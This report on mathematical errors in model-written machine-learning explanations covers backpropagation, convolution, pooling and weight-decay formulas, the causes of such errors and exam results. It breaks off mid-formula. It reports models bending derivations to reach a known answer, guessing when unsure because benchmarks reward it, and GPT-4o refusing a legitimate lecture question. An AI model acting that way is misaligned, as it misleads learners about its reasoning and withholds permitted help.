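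A layer's weight gradient is its error signal multiplied by the previous layer's activations, so it is easy to use activations from the wrong layer. *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* summarises the rule well as "gradient = error × input", but then describes the input as indicating how strongly the sample activated the neuron, which sounds like the neuron's output. *The Backpropagation Algorithm for a Math Student* (Damadi, Moharrer and colleagues, 2023) appears to make the mistake itself. It numbers the network's input as layer 0, so layer l receives the activations of layer l − 1. Its summary algorithm, however, calculates layer l's weight gradient from the activations of layer l. In a single-layer network, this would use the prediction instead of the input. The paper's worked derivation for that case correctly uses the input.

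Damadi and colleagues also define the squared loss without the ½, which doubles every gradient. Either definition is valid, but an explanation is wrong if it gives one loss and the gradient of the other.

### Transposes and products

A missing transpose usually produces shapes that don't fit. In the earlier shape table, Wₗ₊₁ is 4 × 2, so it must be transposed before it can multiply a 4 × 1 error signal. If the matrix is square, the shapes fit with or without the transpose, just as in the forward pass. For example, if the next layer's weights have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and its error signal is (1, 0), the correct product is (1, 2), but without the transpose it is (1, 3).

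However, a backward formula without a transpose may be correct. Damadi and colleagues write the forward pass as Wᵀx + b, so their error signal goes back through W. Boué puts each example in a row and multiplies it on the right by W. The table compares four layouts, leaving out the biases and the activation's derivative.

| Forward | Backward | Weight gradient | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wx | Wᵀδ | δxᵀ | Petersen and Zech |
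| Wᵀx | Wδ | xδᵀ | Damadi and colleagues |
| xW | δWᵀ | xᵀδ | Boué |
| xWᵀ | δW | δᵀx | Wesselink and colleagues |

In every row, W is transposed in exactly one of the two passes. If an explanation transposes W in both passes or in neither, one of its formulas is wrong.

Checking shapes sometimes reveals another error, replacing the elementwise product with a matrix product. For one example, Wₗ₊₁ᵀδₗ₊₁ and σ′(zₗ) are both columns, which can't be multiplied as matrices. But programs usually process several examples at once. With two examples and two neurons, both arrays are 2 × 2, so either product is possible. Let the signals have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and the slopes have rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). The elementwise product has rows (1, 0) and (0, 4), because each zero slope makes the corresponding signal zero. The matrix product has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), which leaves all the signals unchanged.

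For a single example, an author can correctly use a matrix product by placing the slopes along the diagonal of a square matrix, filling the rest with zeros, and multiplying Wₗ₊₁ᵀδₗ₊₁ by that matrix. The notation for elementwise products also varies. Petersen and Zech write ⊙, while Boué writes ∘, which both texts also use for composing functions. A reply can make a correct formula false if it takes ∘ from one source and its meaning from another.

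### Signs and averages

Sources place the minus sign in backpropagation differently. Boué starts from the prediction minus the target, and *Detailed Derivation of The Backpropagation Algorithm* starts from the equivalent −(y − ŷ). Some explanations instead define the error as y − ŷ and add the resulting correction to the weight rather than subtracting it, which also works because the two sign changes cancel.

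An explanation that makes only one of the two changes moves the weight in the wrong direction. In the small network, the loss starts at 0.2672. Subtracting 0.1 times the correct gradient from w₁ lowers the loss to 0.2589, but adding the same amount raises it to 0.2754. A grader therefore can't judge the sign of the error signal without also reading the update rule.

Explanations can also go wrong by mixing a summed loss with an averaged one. Either loss is fine if the gradients match it. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) mixes them for a single-neuron classifier. It gives the gradient of the loss L with respect to zᵢ, the total for example i, as σ(zᵢ) − yᵢ, without dividing by the number of examples n. In the same line, the gradients of L for the weights and bias include a factor of 1/n, so the formulas can't all hold for the same L.

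Suppose there are two examples with prediction errors of 0.2 and 0.4, and both inputs are 1. Applying the chain rule to the book's formula for the totals gives a weight gradient of 0.6, but its formula for the weights gives 0.3. A generous reader could take L to mean the loss of one example in the first formula and the average loss in the others, but a beginner would have no reason to. The book also reports excellent agreement between its gradients and numerical slopes, but that test changes only the weights and the bias, so it can't detect a wrong factor in the formula for the totals.

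*Detailed Derivation of The Backpropagation Algorithm* defines its cost function as an average over m examples, but its code computes the output error signal without dividing by m. This is correct if each signal belongs to one example and the code divides by m later, when it computes the weight gradients. Dividing in both places would make every gradient too small by a factor of m.

### Backpropagation and gradient descent

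Backpropagation computes the gradient, and gradient descent uses it to change the weights. Explanations often merge the two. *RPKT* (2025), a paper about an AI tutor that looks for gaps in a learner's background knowledge, includes the tutor's explanation of backpropagation. The explanation correctly describes computing the gradient for each weight with the chain rule, but gives the purpose of the backward sweep as "to update the weights". The next item in its list is a separate step, "Update Weights", which uses gradient descent.

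Whether the tutor's wording is an error depends partly on how people use the word "backpropagation". According to *On the Origin of Deep Learning* (2017), it originally meant the technique for computing the gradient, but people now widely use it for gradient descent with that technique. Even Boué's abstract calls training by gradient descent "a process known as backpropagation", although the body of the paper uses the word for computing the gradient. A grader should therefore accept the broad meaning if an explanation uses it consistently. The tutor's list uses it inconsistently, so a learner who followed the list literally would update the weights twice.

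The literal reading also leads to a wrong gradient. A program that changes each weight as it moves backwards may change w₂ before using it to compute the error signal for the hidden neuron. In the small network, with a step size of 0.1, w₂ becomes −0.9466 and the gradient for w₁ comes out as 0.2721 instead of 0.2875. The correct procedure computes all the gradients from the old weights before changing any of them.

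The tutor's last item has two more faults. It uses "epochs" and "iterations" interchangeably, but an epoch is one pass through all the training data and usually includes many updates. It also says that training continues until the model "converges to a minimum loss", which gradient descent doesn't guarantee. None of these faults involves a formula, so someone who checked only the mathematics would find no errors in the explanation.

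Synthetic text can correctly explain the difference between backpropagation and gradient descent. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), which studies artificial textbooks as training material for language models, reproduces part of a chapter that derives backpropagation. The chapter attributes the parameter updates to gradient descent and presents backpropagation as an efficient way to apply the chain rule. These two passages are only examples, and nobody seems to have counted how often models confuse the terms.

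Longer derivations give a model more room for errors that look like sound mathematics. *A subtly wrong proof that ChatGPT generated* records a case from research on how neural networks train, though it concerns ReLUs rather than backpropagation itself. The researchers had two sets of random inputs to a ReLU, each with a covariance matrix, which lists how much the inputs vary and how they vary together. One matrix counts as larger than another if subtracting the second from the first leaves a positive semidefinite matrix, which never assigns a negative value to any combination of the inputs. The question was whether the set with the larger covariance matrix also has the larger matrix of average products after the ReLU. ChatGPT produced a subtly flawed proof that it does, and later a counterexample.

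A simple counterexample, constructed for this report, uses two independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1. Doubling the variance of the first input makes the covariance matrix larger. After the ReLU, the matrix of average products changes by a matrix with rows (0.5, 0.066) and (0.066, 0). For the vector (1, −10), the quadratic form of this change is 0.5 − 20 × 0.066, or about −0.8, so the new matrix isn't larger in the required sense. The false claim is tempting because no individual entry decreases.

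### When one value has several effects

The recursion contains a sum because one neuron affects many neurons in the next layer. A sum also appears whenever a network uses a value more than once. Some networks have shortcut connections, which add a layer's input to the output of a later layer. Boué shows that the error signal then travels back along both routes and that the two contributions add up. In the sequel on transformers, *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025), the input to an attention head (a part of most language models) feeds three branches, so it receives three error signals. An explanation that follows only one route gives a gradient with the right shape but the wrong values.

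Convolutional layers use every kernel weight at every position, so their gradients contain many such sums. Take the earlier input X, with rows (1, 2, 0), (0, 1, 3) and (2, 1, 0), and the kernel K, with rows (1, 0) and (2, −1). The layer computes the cross-correlation Y(i, j) = Σ K(a, b) X(i + a, j + b). Raising K(a, b) by h raises each output Y(i, j) by X(i + a, j + b)h. The kernel gradient is therefore

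gradient for K(a, b) = Σ δ(i, j) X(i + a, j + b),

where the sum runs over all output positions. In other words, the error signal slides over the input as if it were a kernel, and nothing turns around. If all four error signals are 1, each entry of the gradient is the sum of a 2 × 2 window of X, which gives (4, 6), (4, 5). (One of the wrong forward procedures in the previous section gave the same numbers. That is a coincidence, which arises because each row of this kernel adds up to 1.)

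The layer adds the same bias at all four positions, so the bias gradient is also a sum, in this case 4. Copying the rule "the bias gradient equals the error signal" from a fully connected layer would give a 2 × 2 array as the gradient of a single number.

### Where the kernel turns

The input gradient needs a turned kernel. An input value at row p and column q reaches the output at (i, j) through the weight K(p − i, q − j), if the kernel has an entry there. Hence

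gradient for X(p, q) = Σ δ(i, j) K(p − i, q − j).

The minus signs make this a true convolution. To compute it by sliding, one pads the error signal on every side with a border of zeros whose width is one less than the kernel's, rotates the kernel by 180 degrees, and slides it over the padded signal. With an error signal of all ones, the input gradient has rows (1, 1, 0), (3, 2, −1) and (2, 1, −1).

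If someone forgets to rotate the kernel, the gradient's rows become (−1, 1, 2), (−1, 2, 3) and (0, 1, 1). The top-left corner is enough to reveal the mistake, because the top-left input affects only the top-left output, through the kernel's top-left weight. That weight is 1, so the corner of the gradient must be 1, not −1.

If the layer instead performs true convolution in the forward pass, the input gradient uses the kernel without rotating it. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois summarise this case as "Convolution forward, Correlation backward". The table gives both gradients for the same X, K and error signal.

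| Gradient | Cross-correlation layer | True-convolution layer |
|---|---|---|
| For the kernel | (4, 6), (4, 5) | (5, 4), (6, 4) |
| For the input | (1, 1, 0), (3, 2, −1), (2, 1, −1) | (−1, 1, 2), (−1, 2, 3), (0, 1, 1) |

Each column is correct for its own layer, but combining a forward pass from one with a gradient from the other is an error, even if both formulas come from reliable sources. Inconsistent notation adds to the risk. Georgia Tech's *L9 Conv Backprop* slides use an asterisk for cross-correlation, while the Illinois slides use it for true convolution, so "the input gradient is δ ∗ K" can be true or false depending on which operation the asterisk denotes.

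Good teaching material is sometimes imprecise about which gradient uses the flipped kernel. *Forward and Backward Convolution Passes as Matrix Multiplication* (2019) quotes Stanford course notes that describe the backward pass "for both the data and the weights" as a convolution "with spatially-flipped filters". This is correct for the gradient with respect to the input data in a cross-correlation layer, but not for the gradient with respect to the weights, which combines the input with the error signal and doesn't use the kernel.

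Code can appear to work even when its kernel gradient is wrong. End-to-End Machine Learning's *2.5 Code tour* describes a cross-correlation call with its two arguments in the wrong order, which reversed the weight gradient. In our example, that would turn (4, 6), (4, 5) into (5, 4), (6, 4). The code ran and "appeared to perform well", likely in part because the other layers could still learn, and the author found the bug only after publishing the course. Learners therefore can't assume an explanation is right just because a program based on it trains successfully.

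### Strides and channels

The explanation "slide the rotated kernel over the error signal" is correct only when the layer moves its kernel one place at a time (a stride of 1). Boué covers the general case. With a stride of 2, the backward pass must first insert a zero between neighbouring error signals. For example, a 5 × 5 input, a 3 × 3 kernel, a stride of 2 and no padding give a 2 × 2 output, so the error signal is also 2 × 2. Adding a border of two zeros on every side and sliding the kernel gives a 4 × 4 gradient, but the gradient should be 5 × 5 like the input. Inserting the zeros between error signals first gives the correct size. If the input is 6 × 6, the output is still 2 × 2, and the gradient needs an extra row and column of zeros for the inputs that the kernel never reached.

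Explanations of convolution can also sum over the wrong channels in the backward pass. Each output channel adds contributions from all the input channels in the forward pass, so the gradient for each input channel must add error signals from all the output channels. One Illinois slide has this sum right, but the slide headed "Convolution forward, Correlation backward" sums over the input channels, even though the gradient is for one particular input channel. For a layer with 3 input channels and 64 output channels, that formula would give 64 sets of gradients instead of 3. An example with only one input channel and one output channel can't reveal the error.

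### Gradients of pooling

Pooling has no weights, so its backward pass only sends the error signal back to the input. Max pooling sends each signal to the largest entry in its window, because a small change in any other entry doesn't affect the maximum. The layer therefore has to store the positions of these entries during the forward pass. Average pooling divides each signal equally among the entries in its window.

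With 2 × 2 windows moving one step at a time over X, and an error signal of 1 for each of the four outputs, the gradients are:

| Pooling | Gradient for the input |
|---|---|
| Maximum | (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 2), (1, 0, 0) |
| Average | (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), (0.5, 1, 0.5), (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) |

In max pooling, the 3 at the end of the middle row is the maximum in two windows, so its gradient is 2. An explanation that overwrites the first window's contribution instead of adding to it would give 1. This faulty rule gives correct gradients when windows don't overlap, as in most textbook examples. In average pooling, the usual mistake is forgetting to divide by 4, which makes every gradient four times too large and the total passed back 16 instead of 4.

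When two entries in a max-pooling window tie for the maximum, such as 5 and 5, the maximum has no single slope with respect to either one. A program may send the whole gradient to one entry or half to each, and an explanation can describe either choice. Sending the full gradient to both is wrong, because raising both entries by 0.1 raises the maximum by 0.1, while those gradients would imply a rise of 0.2.

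## Why do models write wrong or garbled formulas?

Researchers can rarely trace a particular wrong formula to its cause, because many developers don't disclose their training text and some hide part of a model's reasoning. Researchers have proposed several causes, some with much better evidence than others. Other software can also garble a correct formula after the model writes it and before the reader sees it.

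### Errors in the sources

A language model learns from text written by people and other programs, and can learn their mistakes. The clearest case involves a phrase rather than a formula. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the meaningless term "vegetative electron microscopy" to two papers from the 1950s. Scanning had joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in another. A translation slip later produced the same phrase, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by one dot. When the team gave models snippets of the original papers to complete, GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, but the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The source error is a convincing explanation because a model is unlikely to invent such an odd phrase, whereas a missing minus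 sign in a formula could have many causes.

In *Curated Resources and Trustworthy Experts* (2023), Sebastian Raschka described asking ChatGPT about weight decay, a technique that keeps a network's weights small so that the network is less likely to fit noise in its training data. ChatGPT replied that "the most common form of weight decay is L2 regularization", which adds the squares of the weights to the loss. Raschka judged this incorrect because the two methods are related but different. Perplexity, a system that cites web pages for its answers, gave the same wrong answer, and Raschka found the same mistake in the pages it cited.

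Raschka concluded that the models had not made up the claim and that the error came from their training data. The test supports a narrower conclusion, because the cited pages can explain Perplexity's answer but don't show where ChatGPT's came from.

### Is weight decay the same as L2 regularization?

L2 regularization adds a penalty of ½λw² to the loss for each weight w, where λ sets the penalty's strength. Weight decay in the strict sense leaves the loss alone and shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each update. Let g be the slope of the original loss for w. The penalty adds a slope of λw, so plain gradient descent with step size η replaces w with

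w − η(g + λw) = (1 − ηλ)w − ηg.

The right-hand side is weight decay, which multiplies w by 1 − ηλ and takes the usual gradient step. Dive into Deep Learning's *Weight Decay* gives the same derivation.

The two methods differ under Adam, a popular update rule that adapts the step for each weight. Adam keeps a running average m of the slopes and another, v, of their squares, corrects both for starting at zero, and moves the weight by η × m/√v. With L2 regularization, the penalty's slope enters both averages, so Adam divides it by √v too. If the slopes are typically around 10 for one weight and 0.1 for another, the same penalty has about a hundredth of the effect on the first. In *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017), Loshchilov and Hutter proved that no choice of penalty strength makes the methods agree for update rules of this kind. They proposed AdamW, which shrinks the weights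 in a separate step. According to *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025), the methods also aren't equivalent under gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each step over to the next.

The table shows the first update for w = 1, g = 2, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.1. On this update, Adam's corrected averages equal the slope and its square, so the step has size η whatever the slope is.

| Method | New w |
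|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent, penalty in the loss | 0.79 |
| Plain gradient descent, direct decay | 0.79 |
| Adam, no penalty or decay | 0.90 |
| Adam, penalty in the loss | 0.90 |
| AdamW, direct decay | 0.89 |

The penalty has no effect at all on Adam's first update.

It is harder to decide whether ChatGPT's answer was false, because many experts also call L2 regularization weight decay. Loshchilov and Hutter note that this usage is very common. The textbook chapter *Regularization for Deep Learning* and Fleuret's course handout *L2 and L1 penalties* both follow it. PyTorch's documentation page for *Adam* labels the `weight_decay` setting "L2 penalty" and offers the decoupled method as an option. Even the explanation that Raschka accepted qualifies both definitions, with "often" for weight decay and "usually" for L2 regularization.

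The sentences that Raschka quotes from ChatGPT therefore use names loosely but are not false. They would be false if the reply claimed that the two methods agree under every update rule. Leaving out the difference misleads a reader who trains with Adam. The passage that Raschka quotes as an example of the faulty source text is also loose in describing the penalty as "shrinking the weights during backpropagation", since backpropagation in the strict sense only computes the gradient.

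Some sources on this topic contain errors. In the forum thread *Weight_decay in torch.Adam*, a user points out that PyTorch's documentation described Adam's L2 penalty as following Loshchilov and Hutter's changes, while the code used an ordinary penalty. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for Adam with L2 regularization that adds λw after the averaging. If the averages contain only the slopes of the original loss, this formula gives 0.895 in the example above, which matches neither PyTorch's Adam nor AdamW. The formula illustrates why the two methods differ, but a model that repeated it as Adam's update rule would be wrong.

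### Gaps and guesses

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that the first stage of training leads to some errors even if every training document is correct, because some facts follow no pattern and appear too rarely to learn. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a model at this stage to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. By this reasoning, a model should be more likely to get the output-size formula for convolution right, since many tutorials repeat it, than a formula from one obscure paper. But the result gives no error rate for formulas, because a model can derive them, unlike birthdays.

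Later training removes some errors, such as common misconceptions, but according to Kalai and colleagues it can also reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a model unsure of a sign scores better on average by guessing. They propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above t. Even careful sources contain mistakes, and their paper gives the deduction for t = 0.75 as 2, when the formula gives 3.

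### Conventions from different sources

A model can also produce a wrong explanation by combining two correct sources. Loshchilov and Hutter multiply each weight by 1 − λ, while *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* uses 1 − ηλ and gives 0.1 as a typical λ. With a step size η of 0.001, the guide's rule shrinks a weight by 0.01% per update. Putting the guide's λ into Loshchilov and Hutter's formula would shrink it by 10% per update. Course slides from RPI use a third version, 1 − 2ηλ in the notation used here, because they define the penalty without the ½.

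Documented cases come from physics. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (Chung, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 57 problems, from undergraduate to research level. One solution needed the standard wave functions for a particle confined between −L/2 and L/2, which must be zero at both ends. GPT-4o gave sin(nπx/L) for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a cosine formula for even n. At x = L/2, its first sine function equals 1 instead of 0. The sine formula is the usual one for a particle between 0 and L, so the model seems to have mixed two coordinate systems.

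In another problem, the model's answer ignored an extra factor of 1/√2 in the stated interaction. In a third, all the advanced models left out a minus sign that the problem's sign convention required. Chung and colleagues think that the models recalled published results instead of deriving them. The replies sometimes skip the derivation with phrases such as "after a (lengthy) calculation one finds", which supports this view. However, the team couldn't see the full reasoning or training data of OpenAI's models, and it didn't count how often the problem occurred. Someone learning about neural networks risks getting an answer in the usual convention even when the question states a different one.

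### Derivations bent to reach a known result

Chung and colleagues also describe two solutions in which a model made up a rule to get the result it needed. In the first, GPT-4o had to find the imaginary part of a number k, but its expression for k was √(ωσ), which is real when ω and σ are positive. It then wrote that this was approximately √(ωσ) × (1 + i)/√2, where i is the square root of −1. The added factor is a square root of i, which is not close to 1. The line would have been correct starting from √(iωσ), so the model had probably dropped an i earlier.

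The other solution came from o1. Its expression contained the product (1 + γ₅)(1 − γ₅), where γ₅ is a matrix whose square is the identity matrix. The product is therefore zero, as o1 correctly noted, and so was the whole expression. The model then wrote that it should avoid this by expanding without combining the two factors. But rewriting a product this way doesn't change its value, and the zero was a sign that an earlier expression was wrong. In one of several attempts, the model still reached the correct final answer, which the team thinks it guessed or recalled.

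The same thing could happen in an explanation of backpropagation. A model might derive the input gradient of a convolution without rotating the kernel, then add "we now rotate the kernel for consistency" to match the textbook formula. The final formula would be right, but the derivation wouldn't support it. Readers should be suspicious of any step whose only justification is that the result would otherwise be wrong.

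Many of the errors models made on TPBench were simple mistakes. GPT-4o dropped a factor of i between one line and the next, and o3-mini gave an integral the wrong sign. Chung and colleagues report that stronger models made fewer of these mistakes. All the models they tested date from early 2025 or earlier, so current models probably make fewer still.

### Wrong equations in the question

The error may also come from the learner. If they leave the +1 out of the output-size formula for convolution and ask about the earlier example with an input 225 wide, a model that uses their formula will answer 112 instead of 113.

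Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, tested the effect on 400 mathematics problems. They used one model to write correct equations for each problem and another to corrupt them in ways that imitate human mistakes, such as changing a number or an operator. They then gave eight models the problems with the false equations, counting only problems that the model had already solved without them. Accuracy fell from 98% to 86% for GPT-4o-mini and from 77% to 26% for Mixtral-8×7B. (The starting figures are below 100% because models don't always repeat a correct answer.)

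Telling the models to correct false information had mixed results. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose to 88%, but Mixtral-8×7B's fell further, to 21%. Even with this instruction, the models corrected the equations properly in only 48% of cases, made a faulty correction in 35%, and attempted none in 17%. Feng and colleagues think the models treat whatever the user supplies as an instruction to follow. In support, they found that accuracy fell about as much with no instruction as with an explicit instruction to follow the supplied information.

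A proper correction helped three small Llama models most when it came at the start of their reasoning. When the team trained and instructed GPT-4o-mini to correct false equations in its first step, its accuracy returned to about 96%. The weakness can therefore be at least partly fixed, and newer models may have less of it. Learners can avoid the problem by asking for the formula before offering their own version.

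### Damage after the model has written the formula

Models usually write formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language whose commands begin with a backslash. For example, `\times` produces × and `\nabla` produces the gradient symbol ∇. Programs often pass replies to each other in JSON, a text format for data standardised in *RFC 8259* (Bray, 2017). In JSON, `\t` stands for a tab, `\n` stands for a line break, and a backslash itself is written as two, as the database company FairCom explains in its published conventions. If a program puts `\times` into a JSON string with only one backslash, the receiving program reads a tab followed by "imes".

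| LaTeX command | Intended symbol | After decoding |
|---|---|---|
| `\times` | × | a tab, then "imes" |
| `\nabla` | ∇ | a line break, then "abla" |
| `\frac` | a fraction | a form feed, then "rac" |
| `\beta` | β | a backspace, then "eta" |
| `\ne` | ≠ | a line break, then "e" |
| `\sigma` | σ | an error, because JSON has no `\s` |

The error for `\sigma` is the least harmful result because it alerts someone to the problem. The damaged `\beta` is worse because it leaves "eta", the name of another Greek letter, η, which often stands for the step size.

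Extra backslashes and other formatting faults can also make an automatic test mark correct answers as wrong. In *When Correct Isn't Usable*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked models to return mathematics answers in JSON. In two of five runs with Qwen 2.5-7B, a small model, the output had doubled backslashes that the team's program didn't recognise. Those runs scored close to zero even though many of the answers were right. GPT-4o solved 95.7% of a set of word problems but scored zero with a simple prompt, because it wrapped its JSON in formatting marks that the program couldn't read.

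Software can also break individual characters. *Less Is More*, a 2026 report on running small models on phones, describes replacement characters (�) appearing inside words in fewer than 5% of cases. It attributes them to decoding software that apparently split the output in the middle of a character. Mathematical symbols such as ∇ take several bytes each, so the same fault can affect them.

Chat programs can change a correct formula when they display it. Many use Markdown, which italicizes text between a pair of asterisks. The text `2*3 + 4*5` can then appear as "23 + 45", with "3 + 4" in italics, which changes its value from 26 to 68.

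Text extraction does similar damage to the sources that models read. On PyTorch's page about Adam, extraction can turn 1 − β₁ into 1β₁, which changes the factor from 0.1 to 0.9 when β₁ has its usual value of 0.9. One extracted copy of Loshchilov and Hutter's paper has a misplaced bracket in the AdamW update, which makes the decay term enlarge the weights instead of shrinking them. The paper also uses colour to distinguish the L2 version of the algorithm from AdamW. Plain text loses the colour, so both versions seem to apply at once.

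Programs that read formulas from images make other mistakes. *DOCR-Inspector* (2025), a project on checking such programs, imitates typical faults, including deleted brackets, swapped matrix entries and a root sign that covers too much. For example, if a program reads √(ab) + c as √(ab + c), the result for a = 2, b = 8 and c = 9 is 5 instead of 13. The project creates these faults deliberately, so it doesn't show how common they are.

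### Telling damage from a mistake

The best way to tell whether the model or other software garbled a formula is to look at the text exactly as the model produced it, before any other program decoded or displayed it. If that text contains `\times` and the screen shows "imes", the model wrote the command correctly. Developers can usually record this text. Ordinary users may have only a copy button, which often returns the LaTeX source but can't restore anything lost before the program stored the reply.

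When the original text is unavailable, fragments such as "imes", "abla" and "rac" are strong evidence of a backslash problem, especially if only commands beginning with b, f, n, r or t are damaged. The surrounding calculation can also help show which formula the model used. If β₁ is 0.9 and a reply shows 1β₁ but then multiplies by 0.1, the model was probably using 1 − β₁. If it multiplies by 0.9, the model was using the wrong formula, perhaps because of a damaged source. The model's restatement of the formula in words is weaker evidence, because the model may correct a real mistake when it answers again.

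## How accurate are models on machine-learning questions?

Since about 2021, researchers have tested models on machine-learning questions, mostly with university exams and multiple-choice tests. These tests mainly measure answer accuracy, and the models tested are now old. Only one study seems to have had experts check a chatbot's explanations of neural networks one by one.

### Final exams from MIT, Harvard and Cornell

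*Solving Machine Learning Problems* (2021) reported grade-A performance on questions from a machine-learning course, using a network built for that purpose. Drori, Zhang and colleagues (2022) wrote in *From Human Days to Machine Seconds* that the system had overfitted to its training questions and did not carry over to other courses or types of question.

Drori and colleagues tested general language models on 12 final exams with 646 question parts. None of the models could read images, so the scores cover only the 468 parts that didn't depend on an image. The course staff who had graded the students also graded the models, using the same instructions.

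Three of the MIT exams went online after the models were trained, so the models could not have memorised the solutions. On these exams, students averaged 71 out of 100 and the models averaged 63, but the models' average combines scores from a different model or prompt for each exam. ChatGPT, given only the question, as most students would give it, averaged about 51.

The next table gives scores out of 100 for some topics across all 12 exams. The last column shows the best result from the nine combinations of model and prompt.

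| Topic | Parts without images | ChatGPT | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 66 | 68 | 68 |
| Convolutional networks | 54 | 62 | 62 |
| Recurrent networks | 27 | 46 | 72 |
| Regression | 37 | 51 | 57 |
| Classifiers | 72 | 53 | 54 |
| Optimization | 13 | 88 | 88 |

The exams included many open questions, but few were about convolution. For convolutional networks, 57 of the 61 points came from questions whose answer was a choice, a number or an expression. The score of 62 therefore reflects almost entirely whether ChatGPT's answers were correct, and it doesn't show whether ChatGPT could have explained convolution.

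The way of asking mattered as much as the model. On the spring 2022 exam, GPT-3 scored 43 when it saw only the question and 32 when the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step." It scored 69 when the prompt included similar solved questions from earlier exams. (Three questions on this exam repeated questions from 2017, which helped the last score.)

### Applied machine-learning exams from Dublin

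Quille, Alattyanyi and colleagues (2024), in *Machine vs Machine*, gave three chatbots six exams from a final-year course at TU Dublin, three closed-book and three open-book. The team pasted in the text of each question without images and kept the first reply. Two academics marked the replies using the course's marking schemes.

| Chatbot | Closed-book average | Open-book average |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 80% | 62% |
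| ChatGPT 3.5 | 84% | 80% |
| ChatGPT 4 | 98% | 91% |

The students who took these exams averaged 54%. There were only three exams of each kind, so the gap between closed-book and open-book scores could be due to chance, and the team's significance tests did not rule that out.

The chatbots did best on definitions. They did worst on calculations, questions about figures, and questions about bias in data. The low scores on figures mean little, because the chatbots never saw the figures. Both versions of ChatGPT still described the skew of a histogram from a table of statistics that came with it.

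The calculations are more informative. Several questions involved a confusion matrix, a table that counts a classifier's right and wrong predictions for each class. Students use it to compute accuracy (the share of all cases classified correctly), sensitivity (the share of positive cases the classifier finds) and specificity (the share of negative cases it correctly rejects). If 10 of 100 patients are ill, a classifier that calls everyone healthy has 90% accuracy, 100% specificity and 0% sensitivity.

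One 2020 question asked candidates to calculate these measures for two classifiers and choose the better one. Out of 10 marks, Bing Chat earned 1, ChatGPT 3.5 earned 6 and ChatGPT 4 earned 3. ChatGPT 4 got only the accuracy right for each classifier, yet it scored at least 98% on both 2020 exams. Candidates had to answer only three of the four questions, so the totals probably leave out each chatbot's worst question. A chatbot could therefore get a near-perfect exam score despite repeating an error in elementary arithmetic.

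On a bias question about missing data, all three chatbots earned 2 marks out of 6, and the graders described the replies as generic, with no real link to the data. A generic reply may contain no false statements, so these exam marks don't directly measure how accurate the explanations are.

### Questions about a neural-network lecture

Bodonhelyi, Thaqi and colleagues (2024), in *From Passive Watching to Active Learning*, came closest to measuring explanation accuracy. They showed 42 people a 28-minute introduction to neural networks and let them question GPT-4o as they watched. The model received the lecture's transcript and slides with each question. Two machine-learning experts later checked all 248 answers and, after discussing their disagreements, judged 242 of them correct, or 97.6%. If the answers were a random sample, the underlying error rate would probably lie between about 1% and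 5%. (The paper's percentages for separate topics don't match its own counts, so only the total is safe to use.)

Most of the six failures were not false statements. In one, the model refused to answer a legitimate question and told the user to focus on the lecture. Three replies missed the point. For example, when someone asked how to estimate the value of the hidden layer, the model explained how to choose the layer's size. Another reply listed uses of MaxOut, an activation function, only within neural networks, which the experts thought was too narrow.

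In the remaining failure, a viewer asked what the bias adds to the equation, and GPT-4o gave the wrong formula for a neuron's output, y = W·x + b, which leaves out the activation function. This is the same error as the missing σ described at the start, except that here the model itself omitted the symbol. Based on the experts' comments, only one answer in 248 contained a factual error.

That count looks too generous. In the same reply, GPT-4o wrote that a neuron without a bias always outputs zero when all its inputs are zero. This is true of the incomplete formula, but a sigmoid neuron outputs 0.5 when its total is zero. The experts did not mention this error in their comment. They also accepted the model's claim that MaxOut protects against overfitting because it chooses the maximum. That is doubtful, because MaxOut chooses among several totals that each have their own weights, and extra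 weights usually make overfitting easier. If the experts read the other 242 answers in the same way, a stricter grader would probably find more errors among them.

The conditions were also favourable. Many viewers asked simple questions, such as what a hidden layer is, and the model could draw on the lecturer's material. The lecture didn't cover convolution or backpropagation, which take more symbols to explain and so give a model more chances to omit one.

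### Harder multiple-choice questions

By the end of 2024, leading models scored close to the maximum on older multiple-choice tests. *HardML* (Pricope, 2025) introduced 100 harder questions on machine learning and data science, a third of them on deep learning. Each question has at least one correct option, and a model must select all the correct options and no others. With four options there are 15 possible combinations, so a random guess is right about 7% of the time.

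Pricope tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The best, OpenAI's o1, answered 70% of the questions correctly, and most of the others scored about 65%. Giving partial credit for incomplete but otherwise correct selections raised o1's score to 75%. Some senior machine-learning engineers, friends of Pricope, averaged about 69% on short quizzes drawn from the same questions.

o1's error rate of 30% was about three times its error rate on the machine-learning part of MMLU, a popular older benchmark that covers 57 subjects. The comparison implies that o1 missed roughly 10% of MMLU's 112 machine-learning questions. But Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, checked 100 of those questions by hand and found faults in 11. Eight had unclear wording or options, one had several right answers, and two had the wrong answer in the key. The test's own faults are thus about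 as common as o1's errors on it, and a model that scored 90% may have made very few real mistakes.

HardML's key may contain errors too. One of its published sample questions asks how many of 1,000 graded tasks a manager must check to be 95% sure that the average grade is at least 0.8. Grades run from 0.2 to 1 in five equal steps, and the question assumes the largest possible variance. Even if every checked task earns the top grade, the number of checks N must satisfy

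1.645 × σ/√N ≤ 0.2,

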